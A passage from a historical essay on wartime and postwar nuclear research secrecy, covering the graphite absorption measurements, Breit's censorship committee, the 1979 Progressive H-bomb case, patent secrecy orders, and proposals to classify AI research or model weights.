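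Hanle was right about the cause. For neutrons like those in Bothe's sphere, Park and colleagues use an effective boron cross section of 619 barns, below the reference value of 767. Seven boron atoms per million therefore add about 4.3 mb, more than the 3.15 mb from the carbon itself. A little cadmium brings the total to 7.7 mb.

By the time of Hanle's second report, the Army had decided against carbon. After the German advance failed outside Moscow in December 1941, the Ordnance Office announced that it could justify the uranium work only if it was certain of an application in the foreseeable future. Its review, dated 28 February 1942, stated that a reactor with carbon was impossible at Bothe's value of 7.5 mb. The reviewers added that Bothe's graphite had turned out to contain some boron, so the true value for carbon was probably lower. They still rejected carbon because they thought it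 practically impossible to make it any purer. The Army handed the project over to civilian control, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water.

By early 1942 the German Army already suspected that pure carbon absorbs fewer neutrons than Bothe had measured, as the Columbia measurement would have shown, but it still rejected graphite.

### The usual account and the reappraisal of 2025

In the usual account, Columbia's silence kept Germany from using graphite. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the carbon value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and spent the rest of the war short of heavy water. The historian Richard Rhodes thought that secrecy had come just in time, and that Bothe could not check his figure against Fermi's.

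Heisenberg encouraged the part of the story that blamed Bothe. In a 1967 interview he said that Bothe had left air between the graphite blocks and that nitrogen in the air had absorbed the neutrons. In *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, Reed (2020) blamed impurities instead, but he too called the measurement mistaken and wrote that it had set the German programme back irreparably.

Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime results with modern cross sections and reached a different conclusion. Everyone had used a scattering value of about 4 barns, from a 1935 measurement at Columbia, but the true value for these neutrons is 4.93 barns. The low value made the absorption look about a fifth too high in both countries. The table gives Park and colleagues' figures for graphite samples, including impurities.

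| Graphite | Ash (% of mass) | Wartime value (mb) | Corrected value (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite, Germany | 0.092 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGS/AGX, National Carbon | 0.075 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| DCC, United States Graphite | 0.053 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, National Carbon | 0.030 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | – | 3.2 |

The corrected figure for the Siemens graphite suggests that Bothe did not make most of the errors he has been accused of. Park and colleagues obtained 7.7 mb both from his neutron readings and from a simulation of pure carbon with the amounts of boron and cadmium that Hanle had found. If air gaps had also absorbed neutrons, the first result would have been higher than the second, so Bothe's graphite did absorb that much. His mistakes were using Heisenberg's scattering value and attributing boron's absorption to carbon. If he had used Hanle's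 boron figures and the scattering value of 4.5 barns that he adopted in 1944, he would have arrived at 5.0 mb for pure carbon, close to the Manhattan Project's 1942 value of 4.9 mb.

The American figure of 3.0 mb from April 1940, which Columbia kept secret, is very close to the modern value for pure carbon. This is partly an accident, because Anderson and Fermi did not have pure carbon. According to the table, the graphite in their experiment absorbed either 5.2 or 5.5 mb. Park and colleagues think Fermi's use of cadmium very probably explains the low result. He assumed that cadmium stopped only slow neutrons, but it also stops some faster ones, which nuclei capture less readily. By counting these as slow, he underestimated the absorption. This may not be the whole explanation, since Bothe used cadmium in the same way and his readings hold up well.

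### Why American graphite was good enough

Fermi ran into the boron problem in January 1941, about two weeks before Bothe. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, had detected boron in graphite from the Speer Carbon Company. When Fermi burned some of this graphite, the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as that amount of boron should have absorbed. Szilard guessed that boron oxide was escaping as vapour. MacPherson replied, much as Bothe would have, that such a loss should be small.

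Szilard kept asking manufacturers for purer graphite until National Carbon told him that it did not want to take on such lengthy research. In February 1941 he thought that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. The German and American programmes were therefore closer than the usual account suggests. However, Fermi kept working with graphite after the January tests, so *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), EPJ H's summary of the new study it published, goes too far in saying that the tests dissuaded both him and Bothe from using it.

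The Americans obtained purer graphite mainly by changing the raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by baking coke, and Speer had found that petroleum coke from the Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania contained very little boron. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists from the American project visited the company and persuaded it to leave out some other ingredients that introduced impurities. In May 1942 a test assembly with the new graphite reached a *k* of 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. National Carbon then made graphite from the same coke under the highest wartime priority, baking it hotter and for longer. The change of coke lowered neutron absorption by 1.0 mb from National Carbon's earlier graphite, and the extra heating lowered it by another 0.4 mb. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

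Siemens had also used imported American petroleum coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940. As the war went on, the company turned increasingly to coke from coal, which contains more impurities. Coke of any kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up graphite for sound practical reasons and that Bothe's supposed blunder was not decisive.

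Popp and colleagues accept this. They call Bothe's measurement absolutely correct and the choice of heavy water the right one. Reed, who is one of them and had also commented on a draft of the 2025 paper, has therefore reversed his earlier judgement. "Absolutely correct" is too strong, since Bothe's value for the graphite was a fifth too high and his value for carbon was more than twice the true one. Their dates also conflict. They say the Army chose heavy water in May 1940 but attribute the choice to the experiment of January 1941, and Bothe was still recommending a test with carbon in June 1940. They also give other reasons for preferring heavy water. Germany controlled the Norwegian plant and paid nothing for its heavy water, and a heavy-water reactor would be compact enough to protect from bombing or perhaps to power a ship.

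The new account is weakest on what German industry could have made if the Army had pressed it. Few records survive from the Siemens head office. In 1947 a former Siemens director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer electrographite for scientific purposes at any time, but that nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably true, and that everything had depended on whether the authorities were interested enough to look into the question. Park and colleagues guess, plausibly, that the director was thinking of hotter baking, which would have left most of the boron in the graphite.

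### What German readers would have learned from the number

Park and colleagues do not discuss what would have happened if Columbia had published its result, so any answer is an inference from the documents they translated. A paper submitted in April 1940 could have reached Germany by the summer. Popp and colleagues show that German physicists were still reading the *Physical Review* then, citing the physicists' use of an article it printed in June.

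The German physicists would at first have learned little from the American result. Since December they had been using 3 mb in their calculations, according to which a carbon reactor would barely work. The result would have confirmed an estimate that Heisenberg did not trust. They also knew that the carbon had to be almost free of boron, and they could not have learned from a cross section where to find such carbon.

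Fermi's measurement of 3.0 mb would have mattered more in January 1941, when Bothe reported 7.5 mb for pure carbon. If Bothe had known Fermi's figure, he would almost certainly have wondered what was wrong with his sample, and he might have looked for boron immediately. But Hanle found the boron by April without American help, and the Army knew about it when it rejected graphite. On this reckoning, publication would have saved the German programme about three months on one question and would not have improved its graphite.

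A better argument for the usual account is that Anderson and Fermi had used several tons of commercial graphite, so a German reader would have concluded that ordinary industry could already make material of the required quality. This conclusion would have been false but encouraging. The French paper of April 1939 had likewise overestimated the number of neutrons released by fission, and German scientists wrote to Berlin after reading it. A measurement by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1938, might have given the German Army the interest in graphite that Heisenberg later said it lacked. The Americans had this encouragement from the start, and it may have helped them persist with graphite until they found the Kendall coke.

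In 1942 Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, published a compilation of neutron data in a German physics journal. It gave carbon's absorption as 3 mb and credited the figure to a private communication from Bothe, who had not measured any such value. Diebner later attributed the mistake to a misprint. The low value had no apparent effect on the German programme. This counts only slightly against the usual account, because the Army had decided against graphite that February, the leading physicists knew Bothe's real result, and a measurement published by Fermi in 1940 would have carried more weight.

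Even an enthusiastic German programme would have had trouble finding the materials. According to Popp and colleagues, the first Chicago reactor contained over 350,000 kilograms of graphite, 5,600 kilograms of uranium metal and 36,000 kilograms of uranium oxide. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, and a reactor using the Siemens graphite would have needed to be larger than the Chicago one. The corrected value of 7.7 mb is a little below Höcker's limit, although he used the same faulty scattering value. A former student of Bothe calculated in 1980 that a reactor using this graphite could have run, but Park and colleagues consider it impractically large.

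The silence therefore probably deprived Germany of some encouragement and an early warning about Bothe's sample, but it is unlikely to have prevented a German reactor. Szilard and Pegram could not have known this, because they had no access to Heisenberg's reports, had no sample of Siemens graphite, and did not yet understand how much boron mattered. They knew that the measured value made graphite a promising moderator and that Germany had physicists able to use the result. Fermi and Anderson gave up a publication by withholding it, but they could continue their own work.

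### The Soviet Union, France and Britain

Publication might have made more difference in other countries. Weart points out that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator, and Joliot's group in France had committed itself to heavy water. When France fell in June 1940, Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, where British scientists followed their lead and came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the Columbia value could have redirected all these programmes.

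Britain was at war with Germany, and its physicists were among those Szilard had wanted to share manuscripts with in 1939. Keeping a paper out of journals hides it from friends as well as enemies unless someone sends the friends a copy privately. At Cambridge, Halban and Kowarski measured carbon themselves and made the same kind of error as Bothe, probably because their graphite also contained boron. They were in touch with the Allied project, so they could eventually compare their result with Fermi's.

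## The route to plutonium, 1940, and the physicists' own censorship committee

A few weeks after Fermi agreed to keep the carbon value secret, Szilard learned of another paper that he wanted to stop. Turner's *Letter to Leo Szilard* (1940), dated 27 May, came with a draft titled "Atomic Energy from U238" that Turner meant for the *Physical Review*.

### Two papers on the same route

Turner considered what happens when uranium-238 captures a neutron without splitting. It becomes uranium-239, which is radioactive. When its nucleus emits an electron, one of its neutrons becomes a proton, and the atom moves up one place in the periodic table. Two such steps lead from uranium, element 92, through neptunium to plutonium, element 94. Turner predicted that plutonium would be fissionable. The prediction was reasonable, because a plutonium nucleus made this way has an odd number of neutrons, 145, as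 does uranium-235, with 143. An incoming neutron pairs with the odd one, which releases extra energy that helps split the nucleus.

Turner had found a possible use for more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. According to Weart, he did not realize that he was describing the easiest way to build an atomic bomb. He told Szilard that his speculation seemed too wild to do harm, but that somebody else should judge. The secrecy also puzzled him, since newspapers had recently given so much space to the separation of uranium isotopes.

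Szilard knew, as Turner did not, that a graphite reactor would supply the neutrons to make the new element in quantity. He had spent much of the past year working out how to build one. In *America 1938 through November 1940* he recalled that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this element, although its importance was obvious once Turner had pointed it out. Szilard also saw that chemists could separate it from the uranium. He wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, which implied an official move to withhold such work, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

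On 15 June the journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had carried out the first step of Turner's route in the laboratory. But they were studying elements heavier than uranium, and Weart writes that they failed to connect their work with the fission problem.

The *Physical Review* had probably received Turner's note by then, so it was holding back the prediction while printing evidence for the first step. Tate, the editor, had known about Szilard's campaign since 1939, but the campaign was then about the neutrons released by fission, so a letter about a new element may not have looked dangerous to him.

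Turner knew what the end product should do, Szilard knew how to get enough neutrons to make it, and the Berkeley physicists knew that the first step occurred. Anyone who had all three pieces could describe the whole path from natural uranium to a bomb. McMillan and Abelson could not have worked it out from their own experiment, however carefully they considered the risks. Turner could not see the whole path either, but he had consulted someone who could.

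### Protests and private warnings

The neptunium letter brought protests from scientists interested in fission, some of them in Britain. Weart thinks the protests helped settle American physicists' argument over secrecy.

Szilard wrote to Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, about the next result the laboratory might publish. In two letters, Szilard (1940) asked him to keep secret any discovery that slow neutrons could split "element 239". (He was using the mass number, which neptunium and plutonium share.) On 12 July he wrote that if the element split readily enough, this would be one of the most important facts about the chain reaction. He did not explain why, but offered to give the reasons himself or have them sent through official channels. He wrote again on 6 August, chiefly because he feared a leak to the newspapers. He expected that if Berkeley sent such a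 result to the *Physical Review*, someone would officially ask Lawrence to delay it.

Szilard did not know whether anyone at Berkeley was looking for this fission. By asking for secrecy, he told another laboratory which property of the new element mattered most, and a less friendly reader would have found the letter as useful as a paper. Warning someone about a danger they have not noticed creates this risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The risk was small here, because Lawrence was on the same side and Turner had written to him the day before Szilard did. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein dates the discovery of plutonium at the University of California to that December.

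Weart believes it was good that Turner held back his paper, because it could have given the Germans and others an essential clue. But other physicists were close to the same idea. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist in the Uranium Club, suggested in a secret report of July 1940 that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new explosive. In Britain, Cockcroft wrote a letter dated 28 December 1940 that recommended looking into plutonium, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, and the British liaison officer in Washington passed it on to Lawrence. Withholding Turner's prediction therefore delayed the German theorists by at most a few weeks. Secrecy did more good once Berkeley had a measured result, because von Weizsäcker had only a prediction, and an army can ignore a prediction more easily than a measurement.

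Turner's suggestion also went unused for a time in America. Szilard and his colleagues hoped that a technical subcommittee under Briggs would let them approach laboratories around the country about it. Szilard recalled that when the subcommittee met in Washington, Briggs announced that it would dissolve at the end of the meeting. Szilard and Fermi were not citizens and Wigner had only recently become one, and Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on their advice and the chain reaction failed. By Szilard's account, uranium work then stopped for six months. Because the idea was under voluntary secrecy, it reached only the people someone thought to write to, whereas a published paper would have reached other American laboratories without Briggs's help.

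### When the committee began

Szilard had hoped from the beginning that the government would deal with secrecy. At the uranium committee's meeting in late April 1940, the only response came from Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer, who suggested that the physicists might censor themselves as they thought necessary. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to do this. He had discussed the problem at length with Szilard and Wigner, and as a new member of the National Academy of Sciences he sat in the Division of Physical Sciences of its National Research Council.

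The two main accounts differ on the dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* says that Breit proposed a censorship committee at the division's meeting in April 1940, and that the Council set one up "a little later that spring". Weart places the proposal, the committee's appointment and Breit's first letters to editors around the beginning of June.

Most likely, Breit spoke in April and the committee started work in June. The official history appeared only five years later and identifies the meeting. Weart relied partly on Breit's memory, and Breit gave no date for the meeting in the interview available online as AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975).

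Letters from the time suggest that the work itself began in June. On 23 May Szilard wrote to Tate, warning that more papers on fission would soon arrive and might raise questions of principle. He proposed to consult his colleagues and then Briggs, but did not mention a committee for reviewing papers. After reading Turner's draft a few days later, he asked Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist, to try to set one up. Nobody stopped the neptunium letter in mid-June. German troops were already pursuing the remains of the French army when Lawrence wrote to Breit to accept his plan.

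### How the committee worked

The Council's new Reference Committee dealt with every field of possible military interest, although Breit had proposed it mainly because of uranium. According to the official history, its chairman was Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician. Breit remembered Frank Jewett as chairman, but he was speaking 35 years later. Breit led the first subcommittee, on uranium fission, whose other members were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner. He recalled describing its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

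Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative and asked them to take part voluntarily. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the subcommittee's members for comment, then told the editor their decision. The subcommittee released papers it thought innocuous and withheld the rest, which only a limited number of people working on the subject could see. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

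The arrangement addressed the problem that the two papers on plutonium had exposed. McMillan and Abelson had not known why neptunium mattered to anyone working on reactors. Wigner and Pegram knew about the reactor work, and Breit was in close touch with Fermi, so they could recognize the significance of a paper that looked harmless to its author. But the editors decided which papers were doubtful enough to send them, so a result could still be published if neither its author nor the editor noticed its importance.

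The reviewers also had to know the secrets they were protecting, and Breit chose people he trusted, without any official clearance. He recalled that he did not add Szilard to the group because some people were prejudiced against him, and that he had great trouble over the theorist Hans Bethe, whom someone in a high position considered unreliable. Szilard had been asking for such a system since 1935, and although he was not in the group, AIP lists him among the correspondents in Breit and Tate's surviving files on the restrictions.

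Some scientists objected at first. Lee DuBridge was sceptical at the meeting and later told Breit that he had been wrong. Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks Breit's system covered all American research on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

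The committee succeeded where the telegrams of 1939 had failed, although it used much the same method of dated manuscripts and private circulation. It did not need the agreement of Joliot or anyone else abroad. Its request carried the authority of the National Research Council, and the fall of France had made the danger plain. The official history calls the arrangement very successful and praises the scientists for their complete cooperation. It also records that most physicists soon took up war work, which left almost no papers to review. The physicists' restraint was therefore really tested only in the first year or so.

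### Credit for unpublished work

Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists who gave up publication had gone no further, so under Breit's plan an author received only a record of the submission date and a promise of later publication. The plutonium papers tested this arrangement. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley sent the *Physical Review* two letters in early 1941. In the January letter they reported that they had fired deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at uranium and produced neptunium, some of which decayed into what they suspected was element 94. In March they confirmed it. McMillan, whose neptunium letter had caused the protests of the previous summer, co-wrote the January letter.

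The journal held both letters for five years. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs their release from correspondence in the archives of the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal. On 5 March 1946 Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed and gave Edward Condon, the society's president, a chance to stop them. Condon took three weeks to answer. He thought further delay would only harm research, but he advised Tate to consult Richard Tolman, who had just finished chairing the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, because of what Condon called "spy scare hysteria".

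Tolman replied that the articles belonged to their authors, and that neither they nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He added that an article might conflict with the Espionage Act, so a prudent editor would seek advice. He suggested John Ruhoff, then in charge of declassification. Tate had already warned Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters. They came out in the April issue, and nobody knows whether Tate asked Ruhoff.

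Szilard had the same trouble with his reactor paper that spring. He told Tate that an author should not have to decide what national defence allowed, and suggested that Tate submit the paper to some authority. Tate instead advised Szilard to write to Ruhoff. Szilard then read the Army's declassification guide to check whether he could publish, and remarked to Tate that the guide was itself secret.

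Although Breit's committee had known who could stop a paper, neither Tate nor Szilard was sure six years later who could approve its release. The 1939 telegram had also left this question open. Because the withholding was voluntary, nobody had a duty to end it, and each person whom Tate or Szilard asked could safely recommend asking someone else. Tate finally went ahead with publication because the authors wanted it and because he judged that the official history had already indicated everything in their letters.

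Seaborg and McMillan did not lose by the delay, since they shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But their prize shows little about how the less famous authors on Tate's list fared. A graduate student looking for a post in 1941 could hardly have waited until 1946 for a publication. The journal was open about the delay. In a note quoted by Bernstein, printed with another of the Berkeley group's letters, on the properties of plutonium, it explained that the letter had been "voluntarily withheld" until the end of the war and that parts of the text had been omitted to meet declassification standards.

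### What the silence revealed

Anyone who had followed American work on fission could notice when papers on it stopped appearing. Two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had an early hint of this. In 1940 they discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and they reported it in a letter in the *Physical Review*. No American responded. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later counted this lack of response among the things that convinced the Soviets that America was developing a bomb, according to JF Ptak Science Books, which quotes him by way of the American physicist Herbert York. One unanswered letter is weak evidence, and Golovin already knew about the bomb project when he gave this account.

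Flerov had better evidence in 1942. Soviet nuclear research had stopped the year before, when most physicists moved to war work, and he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He wanted the research to start again but had not persuaded his colleagues or government officials. According to The New York Review of Books, which draws on the historian David Holloway, he then saw that American journals carried no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that there was a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, reports that the weekly *Moscow News* first printed Flerov's text in full in 1988. Flerov had also found no reference to fission in recent British or German journals.

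The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) that secrecy may have hidden important details but gave away "the high-order bit", meaning the most important piece of information, which was that fission looked promising enough to pursue in the middle of a war. He calls Flerov's inference arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead.

This probably gives the letter too much weight. The review of Holloway's history finds it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Stalin was also receiving reports from spies. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* describes documents from 1941 to 1946, released by Russian intelligence in 1992, that show how much detailed information the spies obtained. The spying had therefore begun before Flerov wrote. Spies could also report how far a project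 had got and which methods it was using, while missing papers might suggest only that it existed.

The order of events also suggests that Flerov's letter was one influence among several. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington that publishes Soviet documents, dates the start of a small weapons programme to late 1942 or early 1943 and credits both the Soviet scientists who urged it and the intelligence reports. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account of Flerov's life, says the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed that the West was working on a nuclear project. Even then, Stalin did not commit much to the Soviet programme. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support.

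Breit's committee was only partly responsible for the silence that Flerov noticed, since American physicists who had left fission for radar or other war work would have published little about it anyway. The censorship was also public. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Because the announcement covered all of science, it revealed less about fission research than the complete disappearance of fission papers did. The committee could have made that disappearance less noticeable by arranging for a few harmless papers to keep appearing, but by 1942 few of the people who could have written them were still doing research they were free to publish.

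## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979 and secrecy by law

Breit's committee could withhold a paper only if an editor noticed that it was dangerous and the author agreed to wait. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made secrecy the default. The Act transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and created a legal category, restricted data, for information about it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the original definition as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to generate power. A revised Act of 1954, which still applies, added the design of weapons to the definition.

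### Why restricted data is "born secret"

Most classified information in America becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. But anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Quist points out that officials can remove information from this category but cannot add to it.

The law also applies no matter who produces the information. A physicist who has never seen a government document can create restricted data by working out part of a weapon's design at home. She commits a crime if she passes it on intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or help a foreign one. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop her beforehand.

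The reasoning was that a discovery might be important enough to need control even before any official had heard of it. The first draft of the Act, from December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. The final Act covered nearly everything, after Congress had found it hard to draw a line between the two and news had broken early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada.

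Two incidents show how far officials took these powers. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue, and the printing plates, because it contained an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. Bernstein, who knew Bethe well, writes that nobody was more scrupulous about restricted data, but the commission was concerned that a physicist of his standing was writing about the subject at all. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with a private company, applied for three patents on producing fusion with lasers and learned that his work was classified. Scientists in the weapons programme had already had the same ideas in secret, which allowed Brueckner to argue that he had reached them independently and perhaps first. He filed a dozen more applications before the two sides compromised.

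### Morland's article

Early in 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, describes how he used public material and interviews with scientists and employees of the Department of Energy, which by then was responsible for restricted data. He had to recognize which facts mattered, ask the right questions and make educated guesses.

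Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, thought citizens needed this information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Knoll also wanted to show that secrecy did not protect the country. This made the technical details hard to cut, because without them the article would not have shown that an outsider could find them.

The findings of Judge Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* describe the events that followed. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, had a copy delivered to the department and asked it to verify the article's technical accuracy. Officials telephoned two days later to say that the article contained restricted data. At a meeting on 2 March they offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued.

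### The government's argument

The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them. For example, an archive may hold a bank's floor plan, the alarm's manufacturer may publish its manual, and a guard may mention his hours to a neighbour. These facts are not much use to a burglar until someone puts them together.

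The government did not have to show that Morland had obtained a leaked document. In *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column published three days before the main hearing, Goodale (1979) called the government's theory unique because it did not even require proof that anyone had classified the information. The government had to show only that the article fit the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act required.

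Bethe gave evidence for the government. He stated that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons, that the public literature did not contain these concepts, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. The physicist Theodore Postol used Bethe's own 1950 article as a source for his affidavit for the defence.

Warren sided with the government because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country that already had the necessary industry avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider the article a manual, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a group of resourceful scientists. To show that good scientists can overlook simple ideas, he cited a French team of the late 1930s whose equation did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. No nuclear physicist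 noticed the oversight for about a year.

The defendants said that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren replied that even a delay can matter, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to affect the outcome of the war. He also noted that, although the defendants claimed the information was easy to obtain, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion.

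The small number of countries with hydrogen bombs is weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find, because few countries had the industry that Warren himself called indispensable, and some that had it may not have wanted the weapon. Bernstein holds that the information needed for nuclear weapons has circulated for a long time and that the real barrier is the fissile material. Even so, a country that has the material can lose years on a design that does not work, so Warren's argument about time still stands. The same argument supports withholding the neutron number in 1939, when silence might also have gained only months.

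### The injunction

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about Vietnam. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events and mainly threatened to embarrass the government, and because a specific statute covered weapon design. He compared Morland's technical passages to wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had given in 1931 as an example of what a government might stop a newspaper from printing.

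Warren saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. This comparison is powerful, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Warren never estimated that. If a very small chance of annihilation were enough, a judge could use the same reasoning to suppress almost any paper on nuclear physics.

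Warren disliked the choice and tried to avoid it. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle out of court, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and media representatives, to review the disputed passages. They did not agree, and in late March he issued a preliminary injunction. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

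### How the information came out anyway

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and his written answer was secret, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. While the case was on appeal, other newspapers published the information, including the *Press Connection*, which printed a letter that also gave its sources. The government then dropped the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared in the November issue with a new subtitle, "To Know How Is to Ask Why", according to EBSCO.

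The government described a fairly specific path to misuse, including which passages it considered dangerous, what a reader would build with them and what kind of reader could do it, although Warren named no particular country in his opinion. In this respect the case resembles the graphite measurement. But the Columbia physicists knew of nobody else who had their result, whereas Morland's sources were available to anyone with enough patience and some knowledge of physics. The injunction bound Morland, the magazine and their employees and agents, but it did not stop anyone else from using the same sources.

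The lawsuit also publicly confirmed that Morland was right. Public sources already suggested several possible designs, and a foreign physicist reading the article in a small magazine would have had to judge whether Morland's was correct. Warren's published findings largely answered that question. He wrote that the article was more accurate and complete than anything previously published, and that no correct description of the American design was in the public domain. Day had asked the department to verify the article, and the government did so in open court. Alex Wellerstein writes in his blog Restricted Data (2015) that Morland's account became the standard depiction of how such a weapon works, apparently validated by the government's interest in the case.

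Before suing, the officials telephoned the editors, then met them and offered to change only certain passages, which would have drawn much less attention than a lawsuit. Once the magazine refused, they could either let a correct description appear or go to court and thereby confirm that it was correct. They might have done better to say nothing, but they would have had to trust foreign weapons scientists not to test the design with their own calculations. The suit delayed the article by about half a year. It is not known whether the article ever helped any country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner.

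### Compulsory review of patents

The Progressive case left the law unsettled because the government dropped it before a higher court could rule. Another American law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, had by then been imposing secrecy on private ideas for decades with much less publicity. Under the Act, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies and must issue a secrecy order if an agency asks for one.

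In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations reported that the armed services' patent board had requested over 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years. An order required only an agency head's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945.

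The secrecy orders were also slow to end. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because destroying the leftover tiles would have cost around $650,000, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. Szilard had a similar problem in 1946, when he could not find anyone willing to release his reactor paper. Compulsory review makes clear which agency can stop a publication, but gives that agency little reason to allow it.

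### Proposals to classify AI research

Several researchers have recently asked whether such laws could apply to AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a scheme in which Congress would let agencies classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside government. Anyone who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from hostile users and to slow the development of AI systems that their makers cannot control.

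The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat academic research, and probably commercial research too, as protected speech, so an order against publication would be a prior restraint. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it could point to the known power of the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. A court would probably require the government to show something close to a specific path to misuse, and general caution would not be enough.

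They also conclude that no existing agency has the authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Enforcing it would be difficult, because people can do and share AI research on personal computers, and prosecuting a leak may force the government to reveal more secrets at trial.

Mark and Scher suggest that born secrecy may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have them and, as far as is publicly known, no terrorist group does. If Bernstein is right that materials are the real barrier, the spread has been limited mostly by controls on uranium and plutonium. AI research has much weaker physical barriers, so limiting its spread would depend more on secrecy, which would also be harder to enforce.

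Zhang and Henderson ask a narrower question, whether an AI model's output could be restricted data under existing law, and they think it could. A model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data even if it has combined only public sources, much as Morland did. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, and perhaps only the answers would be secret. If a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can remove the filters and nobody can recall the weights. In that case, the weights themselves might be born secret.

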